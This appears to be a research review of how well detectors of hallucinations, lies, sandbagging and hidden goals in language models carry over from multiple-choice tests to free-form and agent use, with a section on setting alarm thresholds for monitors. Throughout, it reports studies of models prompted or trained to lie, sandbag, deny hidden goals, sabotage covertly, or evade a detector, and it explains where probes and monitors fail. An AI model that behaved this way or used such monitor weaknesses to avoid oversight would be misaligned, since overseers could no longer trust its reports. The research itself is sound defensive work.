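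The best training method also depended on the format. Training on the share of wrong answers raised the average AUROC on all three sets of open questions, but on MMLU-Pro, which is multiple choice, it lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who chose a training method by its multiple-choice results would have rejected the method that worked better on free-form answers.

Even an accurate prediction made before the model answers gives only one score for the whole reply. That score could indicate that a biography will probably contain errors, but not which dates to check.

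### Multiple choice, short answers and summaries in one benchmark

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. They trained the supervised detectors separately on each dataset, so the results show how hard errors are to detect in each kind of text but say nothing about transfer. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | ARC, multiple choice | CommonsenseQA, multiple choice | TriviaQA, short answers | TruthfulQA, short answers | XSum, summaries |
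| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, agreement among replies | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| SAPLMA, probe | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| PRISM, probe with a guiding prompt | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

All five detectors did better on the free-form trivia answers than on either multiple-choice set. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions would produce this gap, but the questions also differ between the formats. Each detector's scores on the two multiple-choice sets differ by at least 0.11, so the choice of questions matters a great deal even when the format stays the same.

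None of the 16 detectors scored above 0.70 on XSum summaries for any of the four main models. Length can't explain the low scores, because the models had to summarise each document in one sentence. The labels may be part of the problem, because a language model judged each summary against a reference and could have marked a good summary wrong for emphasising a different fact.

The benchmark may also overstate how well the weakest detectors work. Many of its AUROCs are close to 0.5 but none is below it, even though detectors no better than chance should sometimes score below 0.5. This suggests that Li and colleagues may have chosen separately for each dataset whether a high score meant an error. A monitor would need labelled answers from its own users to make that choice.

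### Why long replies are the better training data

The 0.10 gap is between two probes tested on the same long replies, so any extra difficulty in monitoring long text can't alone explain the asymmetry. The short training data must lack something, which could be variety, several labelled entities in the same text, or examples that come late in a long text. Each explanation leads to a different prediction.

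| What short training data lacks | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Variety of subjects and errors | Short answers from many datasets would close the gap, and long replies on a single topic would transfer badly |
| Right and wrong entities in the same text | Probes trained on short answers would recognise error-prone topics but not the wrong entities within a reply |
| Entities that follow a lot of text | Probes trained on short answers would work near the start of a reply and get worse towards the end |

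Of the three explanations, variety has the most support. The long prompts covered law, science, biography and citations, while TriviaQA contains only trivia questions. Liu and colleagues found that adding datasets helped probes far more than adding examples from the same datasets, which would explain why more trivia didn't close the gap. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) likewise found that probes were near chance outside their training data, even on question-answering tasks with a similar structure. But more trivia wouldn't help under the other two explanations either, so the persistent gap isn't enough to choose between them.

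The number of labelled entities per text could matter because a probe trained on short answers can succeed by recognising difficult questions. Suppose a reply on a familiar topic has one wrong entity out of ten, and a reply on an obscure topic has six out of ten. Suppose also that a detector gives every entity in the obscure reply the same high score and every entity in the familiar reply the same low score. Pairing the 7 wrong entities with the 13 right ones makes 91 pairs, of which the detector ranks 54 correctly and ties 33. Its AUROC is (54 + 16.5) / 91, or 0.77, although it can't distinguish wrong entities from right ones within either reply.

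AUROC pooled over entities from many replies can be high even when a detector can't tell which entities within a reply are wrong. Computing AUROC separately for each reply would reveal this failure. It would also show whether training on long replies teaches a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect entities in a single text.

The position of an entity could matter because each part of a long reply depends on what the model has already written. When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues compared short and long answers from 16 models, accuracy in the long ones changed with position, and right and wrong answers tended to come in runs. A probe trained on short answers has no training examples in which an entity follows several of the model's own mistakes. The study didn't test detectors, so whether this makes the probe worse is unknown.

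A researcher could test this directly by asking a model for the same facts alone and at different points in a long reply, then scoring all the answers with the same frozen probe. Repeating the test with probes trained on one short-answer dataset and on many would separate the effect of an answer's position from the effect of variety in the training data. Obeso and colleagues changed the subject, the length and the method of labelling together, so their result doesn't show which of these a developer would need to match.

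## Detectors of lies and concealed knowledge

To label a statement as a lie, researchers need evidence of what the model believes. They usually infer its beliefs from its other answers, which often have a different format from the suspected lie.

### How researchers label a lie

MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, builds each item around a proposition with one blank, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was or was not above 5%. The blank takes one of two values or a number. Ren and colleagues first give the model a task that creates a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement for an employer with something to hide. They then ask it neutrally about the proposition three times to establish its belief, and for two-valued propositions they add two indirect questions about related details. If these answers conflict, the model can't count as lying. A second language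 model converts each reply into a value for the blank, and a program compares the values.

A reply that does not commit to a value, such as one that only reports what "some people say", counts as evasion. The method also does not cover statements that mislead by omission.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic procedure's for 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, after taking it out of its role, whether its replies had been truthful. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had not been evasive. The labels also vary from run to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the items in a single run, but lied at least once in ten runs on 42.1%.

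Researchers can label a model's statement a lie by comparing it with an answer the model gave in a different format. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model plays the spokesperson for a celebrity family. When someone asked directly whether a member of the family had been convicted of a crime, the model answered "Yes". When a local man asked about the rumour, it wrote a paragraph denying any conviction. Using the one-word answer as evidence that the paragraph is a lie means assuming that the model would also have told the truth in prose if it had been under no pressure.

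That assumption can fail. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models sometimes state a fact correctly on its own but get it wrong in a long reply, and the models in *Fake Alignment* gave safer answers to open questions than to multiple-choice ones. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its replies under pressure. It doesn't intend to lie in the other 90%, but a tenth of those replies still contradict its one-word answer. The comparison labels 19% of the replies as lies, and almost half of those labels are wrong. Asking the neutral question in prose as well would expose these cases.

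### Fine-tuned detectors and new types of lie

Hopkins and colleagues elicited lies in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The settings mix lettered choices with free text, as these four show.

| Setting | Reason to lie | Form of the lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | The prompt threatens to shut the model down if it plays too well | A choice between two moves |
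| Password cracking | The user wants to get into their boss's email | A choice among four options |
| Starred answers | Earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right option | A written explanation that doesn't mention the star |
| Product recall | The model plays a company's media specialist | A statement in prose |

They had originally labelled lies from changes in the model's answers, which worked badly for sycophancy. Mentioning the user's opinion can randomly change an answer in either direction, but this rule counted every change towards the user's opinion as a lie. They then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information about how each one arose, which changed about 25% of the labels. In a check of ten examples of each type, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten for sycophancy, but on only seven for unfaithful explanations and six for games.

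The detectors were Gemma-3 models fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer with a single letter whether it contained a lie, A for yes or B for no. They were trained on half of the lie types and tested on all of them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not improve transfer. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

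The type of lie and the format changed together, so the failures can't be attributed to format alone. A chess move and a press statement differ in motive and subject as well as in whether the model picks a letter. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play scenarios, and lettered options can't explain that failure because both sets came from MASK, where the model replies in prose. Training on one kind of claimed inability, in tasks with ASCII text, did help to detect deliberately bad chess. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. Format could be part of that similarity, but measuring its effect would require asking the same question under the same pressure, with and without options.

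A different problem with the starred answers is that the star may influence the model's choice without the model having access to that influence when it explains the choice. In that case, the model is making up a plausible reason, much as people do, and training it to confess can't work because it has no access to the real reason. Consistent with this, models did better when the prompt asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when it asked whether they themselves had.

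### Recognising the answer a model conceals

A detector can also look for the answer a model is hiding. This helps catch sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), because a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model knows the right one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method called the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and measures which one produces the strongest response.

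In the version for language models, the model reads a question with its options, and the method records the activation at the last token of each option. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, it computes

direction = average of (activation for the right option − mean activation for the wrong options)

On a new question, the method selects the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction as the one the model "recognises". Dingeto told eight models from five families to contradict what they knew when answering. The method still identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models didn't know. Guessing among four options would give 0.25.

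The four options matter because, with only two, a probe can find the concealed answer by reading the model's output and reversing it. If a model always lies on true/false questions, an answer of "false" means the statement is true. One probe reached 0.985 on a two-option task, but when Dingeto checked for this problem by fitting the probe on honest answers and testing it on concealed ones, its accuracy fell to chance. With four options, reversing the output rules out only one answer, and guessing among the other three is right a third of the time. True/false questions are therefore an especially poor way to validate a detector of concealed knowledge. Reversing the output doesn't work in free-form text, because knowing that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia doesn't identify which city is.

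Dingeto then tried the method on free-form trivia questions. These have no answer options, so the method builds a list of candidates by sampling the model's own answers, both while the model is concealing knowledge and while a prompt or trigger makes it cooperate. It removes duplicates, places each candidate after the question, and reads the activation at the candidate's last token.

| | Honest model | Model trained to sandbag |
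| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in picking the right candidate | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy from the candidates' text alone | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| AUROC for telling concealed answers from unknown ones | Not applicable | 0.776 |

On the honest model, the method scored 0.71, while guessing would have scored 0.42 because many questions had only two or three candidate answers. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about which free-form answer is right, but that model was not concealing anything. On the sandbagging model, the method beat the text-only comparison by only 0.06, so Dingeto relies on the AUROC of 0.776 as the main free-form result.

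The detector behind that AUROC isn't quite the one that worked with options. With options, the score is the gap between the most recognised option and the one the model chose:

score = highest recognition among the options − recognition of the model's answer

This method worked poorly on free-form answers, because a list built from the model's own samples nearly always contains an item with a high recognition score. Dingeto instead used the highest recognition score alone. The same readout of activations worked on free text, but the rule for raising an alarm had to change.

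The free-form detector has been shown to work on only one model and only on factual questions. Its candidates are sampled answers, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger that makes a model cooperate might never see the right answer among them, and an auditor who does know the trigger could use it to get the answer directly. The method also fails against a model trained to evade it. One such model still answered 71% of questions correctly with the trigger, but the readout's accuracy without the trigger fell to 0.34, close to the 0.31 for questions the model didn't know.

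### Lies that a model learned in training

Researchers often test lie detectors on model organisms, which are models trained to have some fault. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that many of these models are lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just have learned to produce those words, and neither would make the claim a lie. The study examined seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that would make their statements lies.

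Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms of their own, which reason openly about a hidden behaviour but deny it in their replies. One is trained to believe that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word endings when translating into French, but answers no if the user asks whether it knows their gender. To check that the belief was more than a memorised line of reasoning, they gave the organisms with beliefs about the user's gender new tasks where the belief was relevant but not mentioned. The organisms built on the newer of two base models acted on the belief in 78% of cases, and those built on the older one in 60%.

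This avoids inferring a belief from a one-word answer, but it is circular in another way. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that the researchers have some way to detect. The test also favours any detector that reads the model's reasoning.

They compared four detectors on these organisms and on models that a prompt had told or encouraged to lie about trivia:

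- A judge model reads the reasoning and the reply.
- The "Apollo" probe, which follows earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, learns from statements that follow honest or deceptive instructions.
- The "did you lie?" probe asks the model that question after its reply and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the reply and looks for unusual answer probabilities.

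These are the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, helped by the way the researchers had verified them.

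The Apollo probe and the "did you lie?" probe ranked the trained lies equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.75, but the Apollo probe's threshold was almost useless. If the scores of honest and dishonest replies are normally distributed with the same spread, that AUROC allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.65, and the Apollo probe only 0.52. Roughly half of the Apollo probe's fall from 0.85 therefore came from worse ranking, and the rest from a badly placed threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set all three thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary replies, which evidently doesn't guarantee a useful threshold for a new kind of lie.

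They also found a threshold error in the released code for the original Apollo probe. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the probe judges a whole reply by its average score. The probe's published detection rate was at least 96% of deceptive replies, with 1% false alarms. After the correction, it caught 73.2%.

Another experiment by Cooney and colleagues helps separate the causes of the drop. They gave ordinary models the same secret about the user's gender through a prompt, without any training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, so they must be poor at detecting this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training weakened it on the organisms.

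Like P(True), the "did you lie?" probe adds a constrained question after a free-form reply, but it still performed worse when the model had come to lie in a different way.

### Role-play, obedience and model identity

A lie detector can also score well by tracking something that accompanies lying in its test data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this using 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each persona answered yes/no questions with a short sentence that implied yes or no, so the answers were free-form but very simple. The dataset has 8,916 responses from three models, and a response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

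Most earlier probes did well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built a test of obedience, in which the right answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

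| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-ups | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same kind of statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

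All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the obedience test, meaning they usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The exception gave reversed scores on other tests too. An ordinary multiple-choice test could fail to reveal this weakness, because nearly every answer obeys the instruction to pick a letter. Free-form replies can follow some instructions and break others, so a probe that tracks obedience might flag a true reply for being too long.

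The researchers built the probe in the last row themselves. Its training data includes yes/no questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so the model can't both obey and tell the truth. The probe was trained only on simple statements and one-word answers, but it also worked on free-form sentences from personas, and its AUROC was at least 0.90 on all three models. This is encouraging evidence that constrained training data can be enough, provided it separates truth from whatever usually accompanies it. The perfect score on the obedience test is less impressive, because the training data was designed to address that problem. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

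The low scores also depend on the definition of a lie. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model might hold different beliefs while playing a persona. If so, a probe that rates the flat-earther's claims as sincere could be correctly detecting the model's current belief. It would still be a poor choice for warning users about false statements.

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found a cruder confound in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. They tested whether a classifier trained on the text of honest and deceptive replies could catch sandbagging. It caught 89% of cases when the test mixed replies from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive replies came from the same model. The classifier had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, and could even separate honest replies by two models. The researchers also found that a monitoring model tended to treat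 wrong answers as suspicious whether or not they were deceptive, so it was partly an error detector.

They instead checked whether a model's answers stay consistent across contexts, which caught 67% of cases with 5% false alarms. *Same Question, Different Lies* develops this approach by asking the same question in several ways. The wordings would need to be chosen carefully, because an honest model can also change its answer when the question no longer lists answer options.

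A judge that reads the conversation can use a subtler clue, which is how likely the model is to know the answer. The research group EleutherAI took part in a July 2026 contest to detect lies in true/false answers, open-ended answers and agents' transcripts. Afterwards, its researchers picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all of them with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the others. Three judge models told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The judges seem to have used their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. Checking only whether a judge model could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82.

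This works when the judge and the model being tested learned the same facts from similar text, which makes trivia an easy test. It would not help detect a lie about the model's own goals. Detectors that use the model's internals were no more dependable in the contest. EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of datasets, and each probe gave significantly reversed scores on at least one dataset.

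### From simple transcripts to working agents

The most favourable evidence comes from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, most of them simple and artificial. To avoid measuring beliefs, they mainly used statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. About three-quarters of the transcripts consist of existing material followed by a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an honest or dishonest reply.

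They then tested the probes on much harder material, including AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their normal work.

| Test | What the model produced | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHADE-Arena, agents with a hidden task | Actions with software tools | 0.987 for the best probe |
| BashArena, agents with a hidden task | Actions with software tools | 0.980 for the best probe |
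| Politically sensitive questions | Open-ended answers | At least 0.98, except on the smallest model |
| Exam questions with a misleading hint | A letter | Close to 1 for the best probes on most of the larger models |
| Organisms with a hidden goal | Denials of the goal | 0.63 to 0.997 |

The strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976 on the two agent tests and cost far more to run. Adding training data kept improving the probes' results on SHADE-Arena, up to the full dataset. Hopkins and colleagues saw no benefit from combining datasets, but they had far fewer kinds of lie and fine-tuned a model to answer with a single letter instead of training a probe on activations.

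The same training data therefore produced probes that worked on lettered answers, open-ended answers and agents. However, in all three settings the probes were often applied to a one-word answer to a question, even though the material before that question changed completely between training and testing. After an agent acts, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. Sabotage is not itself a false statement, but denying it is, so the added question lets the probe detect the bad action as a lie.

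This gets around the format problem, but only if the researchers ask the right question. On BashArena, general questions caused false alarms in long episodes, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, the choice of question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 for the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 for models with 9 billion parameters or more.

The tests also leave out many difficult cases. For the political questions, a judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for deception, and the researchers used only answers above 90 or below 10. For the exam questions, they kept only those where the model had chosen the same letter all ten times before they added the hint. A monitor would also have to deal with half-truths and beliefs the model holds less firmly.

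Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done badly on them. The new probes did much better on most, but so did a simpler method that compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for one of the best probes. The probes did worst on the organism that deliberately fails at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of its behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal until it saw the example.

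The eighth organism was trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to behave normally with users on a free plan. It denies this goal to both groups. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the same denials, although the model's weights were identical. If the goal is inactive when the model talks to free users, those denials are sincere and the probe should not flag them. A neutral question can't settle this, because the answer may depend on which role the model is playing at the time. MASK's neutral questions follow a prompt saying that the model is a helpful assistant, so for a model like this one, they could record what it believes in a different role from the one in which it lied.

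## Setting the alarm threshold and testing a detector for free-form use

Most of the results so far measure how well detectors rank answers, but monitoring requires deciding whether to raise an alarm for each answer. A detector can rank free-form answers as well as it ranked exam answers and still raise mostly false alarms.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 20% of the answers in a validation test are bad, and that the detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it catches 160 of the 200 bad ones and flags 80 of the 800 good ones, so two thirds of its alarms are right. Now suppose that users ask easier questions and only 2% of the answers are bad. The detector works exactly as before, but it catches 16 of 20 bad answers and flags 98 of 980 good ones, so only 14% of its alarms are right. In general,

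share of alarms that are right = b × t / [b × t + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the share of bad answers, t the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of good answers that it flags.

| | Bad answers | Caught | Good answers flagged | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Use, same detector performance | 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Use, worse detector performance | 2% | 60% | 15% | 7.5% |

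The detector's ranking of answers must also have got worse in the last row, because moving the threshold alone would either raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate or lower both. If the scores of good and bad answers are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC has fallen from 0.93 to 0.82. Many published detectors have an AUROC below 0.82, yet more than nine in ten of this detector's alarms are false.

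Removing the answer options often makes errors more common, which causes the opposite problem. If half of the answers are bad, 89% of the alarms are correct, but the detector misses so many errors that 18% of the unflagged answers are bad, compared with 5% in validation.

A detector can have a higher AUROC and still be a worse alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) took a monitor that predicts refusals and retrained it to focus on low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to give at most 10% false alarms, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result was exploratory and used test data Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt with a 5% limit failed.

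### Replies with many claims

A long reply gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 10% of true claims, and these false alarms are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 88% of replies made up of 20 true claims (1 − 0.9²⁰). At 5% per claim, it would still flag 64% of such replies. To flag only 10% of them, it could flag no more than about 0.5% of true claims.

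Suppose 2% of claims are false, and a detector flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If errors and flags both occur independently from claim to claim, 33% of 20-claim replies contain at least one error. Among replies with at least one flag, that share rises only to 36%.

False alarms in the same reply may not be independent. Gao points out that without independence, the share of true replies flagged could be anywhere from 10%, if all the false alarms fall in the same few replies, to 100%. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that false alarms cluster. They built a probe at the company Reflection AI to catch people using an AI agent for hacking. It flagged 0.8% of the passages in harmless sessions, which averaged about 13 passages each. If its false alarms were independent, it would have flagged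 about 10% of these sessions, but it flagged 5.4%. Differences in session length may explain part of the gap.

An operator can avoid the assumption by setting the threshold on whole replies. To do this, the operator takes the highest claim score from each reply in a sample of true replies, then chooses a threshold that few of those scores exceed. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold on whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt a user's work.

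Gao calculates that if the threshold is the highest score among 59 good replies, there is a 95% chance that it will flag no more than 5% of new good replies. (The chance that all 59 score below the level that 5% of good replies exceed is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%.) For a 10% limit, 29 replies are enough. The replies must be independent, so ten replies to the same request count as one. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 were available, and the procedure rightly set no threshold. A threshold set on so few replies may also be high enough to miss most errors.

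### Thresholds in production

This guarantee applies only if the new replies come from the same source as the sample. One of Gao's monitors predicted whether an agent would obey an attacker's planted instructions. Its threshold should have kept false alarms below 10%, but it flagged 14 of 75 good cases, or 18.7%. Such a result would have a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same source.

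Alfano and colleagues set one threshold to flag 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data. On new data, the same threshold flagged 0.56% of sessions from a public collection of coding work, 2.5% of synthetic sessions, 6.9% of sessions from deployment and 19.3% of sessions from one vendor. The vendor figure has a standard error of almost nine percentage points, but the other differences are too large to be due to chance.

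Length can have a similar effect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led to probes in Google's public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that used the highest running average of its token scores flagged 1% of harmless short prompts but 13.6% of harmless long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. Another averaged its scores over the whole prompt. It flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts but missed 99% of the long attacks, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average over such a long prompt. Google's preferred design combines scores within ten-token windows and takes the highest result. It flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts and missed 3% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts.

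When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. They also reduced errors by sending uncertain cases to a language model, which read only about 8% of the prompts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with activation probes followed by a model-based reviewer and further layers of investigation.

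If only 14% of a detector's alarms are right, having a reviewer check them can raise that share considerably. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the right alarms and 10% of the false ones. Then 14 of the 16 right alarms and 10 of the 98 false ones remain, so about 60% of the remaining alarms are right. This assumes that the reviewer doesn't tend to misjudge the same answers as the detector.

Google's and Reflection AI's monitors look for misuse by people, and OpenAI's looks for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by its own models. None of them looks for ordinary mistakes. False alarms were also a problem when checking for errors in the free-form answers of a system that answers medical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. *MAM-AI* (2026) reports that only 36–57% of the alarms from a purpose-built hallucination detector were right, depending on the version of the system. The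 detector also flagged refusals and incomplete answers, which a second model removed after rereading every flagged answer. An ordinary multiple-choice test could not have revealed this problem, because an answer that consists of one letter can't be incomplete.

### Resetting the threshold and recalibrating

The most direct remedy is to choose a new threshold using text from deployment. When errors are rare, controlling false alarms takes few labels or none. If 2% of answers are bad and the operator flags the top-scoring 10% of all answers, the detector flags at most 10.2% of the good ones (0.10 / 0.98). Measuring how many errors it catches still requires labelled errors.

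Suppose every free-form answer scores one standard deviation higher than in validation, with the ranking unchanged. Under the same normal model as before, the old threshold catches 97% of bad answers but flags 39% of good ones, and fewer than 5% of the alarms are right. A new threshold restores the original rates, catching 80% of bad answers and flagging 10% of good ones. It can't do the same for the detector that catches 60% and flags 15%, because that detector ranks answers less accurately than it did in validation. Bringing its false alarms back to 10% lowers detection to about 50%, and only 9% of its alarms are then right.

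Recalibration changes the probabilities instead of the threshold. Temperature scaling, the method that Guo and colleagues favoured in 2017, fits a single number T:

new score = σ(log[p / (1 − p)] / T)

where p is the old score and σ converts the result back to a probability. With a T of 2, a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5 but never past it. It therefore couldn't repair the five free-form scores from the start of the report, which ran from 0.91 to 0.99 when only two of the five answers were wrong. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant inside σ. Isotonic regression is more flexible still and fits any curve that never decreases.

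In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's answer probabilities from 0.166 to 0.056 on school problems and from 0.622 to 0.064 on a harder set. Fifty labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement, but the easier problems needed more because a small sample contained too few errors. If only 2% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors 36% of the time.

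The adjustments did not transfer reliably. The one fitted on the school problems reduced the ECE on the hard set by 0.209, but the one fitted on the hard set more than doubled the ECE on the school problems, raising it by 0.189. This happened even though both sets had the same format, so an adjustment fitted on multiple choice could easily worsen calibration on free-form answers.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

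If only the share of bad answers has changed, an operator can correct the probabilities without refitting anything. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

where b and b′ are the old and new shares of bad answers. In validation, an alarm meant odds of 2 to 1 that the answer was bad. Going from 20% to 2% multiplies these odds by 0.082, which gives a probability of 14%, the same as in the table.

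The rule assumes that good and bad answers each keep their old distribution of scores. If the detection rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate rises to 15%, the rule still gives 14%, but the true figure is 7.5%.

The error gets worse if the operator also has to estimate the new share of bad answers. The usual shortcut is to infer it from how often the detector raises an alarm:

b′ = (alarm rate − f) / (t − f)

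If the detector catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers, as it did in validation, an alarm rate of 11.4% correctly implies an error rate of 2%. The weaker detector raises an alarm on 15.9% of answers because it flags more correct ones. An operator who still uses the validation rates mistakes this rise in false alarms for a rise in errors, estimating an error rate of 8.4% and a corrected probability of 42% that an alarm is right.

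Moving from multiple choice to free-form text changes both the share of errors and the detector's scores, so correcting only for the new error rate is seldom justified.

### Kane's argument from test to use

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as a property of an argument. On this view, a test is not valid or invalid in itself. A test developer makes an argument that leads from someone's performance on the test to a proposed use of the score, and every step of it needs its own evidence. For a detector, the steps would look like this:

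| Step | What it assumes | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | The labels in the test are right | People check a sample of them |
| Generalisation | The result would hold on other questions of the same kind | Held-out questions |
| Extrapolation | The result also holds for the answers users will get | Tests on free-form answers and samples from deployment |
| Decision | The alarms justify the action they trigger | The share of alarms that are right, and the cost of errors |

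Ten thousand more multiple-choice questions would make generalisation nearly certain without adding anything to extrapolation.

Gao similarly distinguishes three claims about probes. The weakest is that the information is present in the activations, which good ranking shows. A stronger claim is that the probe adds something to a monitor that sees the same text, and the strongest is that the probe's alarms are fit for use. None of Gao's four case studies met the conditions for the strongest claim, partly because two had too few test cases.

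Less evidence is needed to justify using a detector just to decide which answers people should review first. This use requires only a ranking, so the detector needs neither calibrated probabilities nor a fixed threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) recommends it for an error probe tested on numerical answers to financial questions. The paper warns that its findings may not extend to free-text answers, so it leaves open whether the probe would rank those well.

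### A test that isolates format

To measure the effect of format, researchers need questions that can keep the same wording with or without options and have one right answer either way. The same model answers each question in three formats, by choosing an option, by giving a short answer and as part of a longer reply. The researchers then train a separate copy of each detector on each format and test every copy on all three. All versions of a question must stay together in either the training set or the test set, so that no detector is tested on a question it was trained on. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set.

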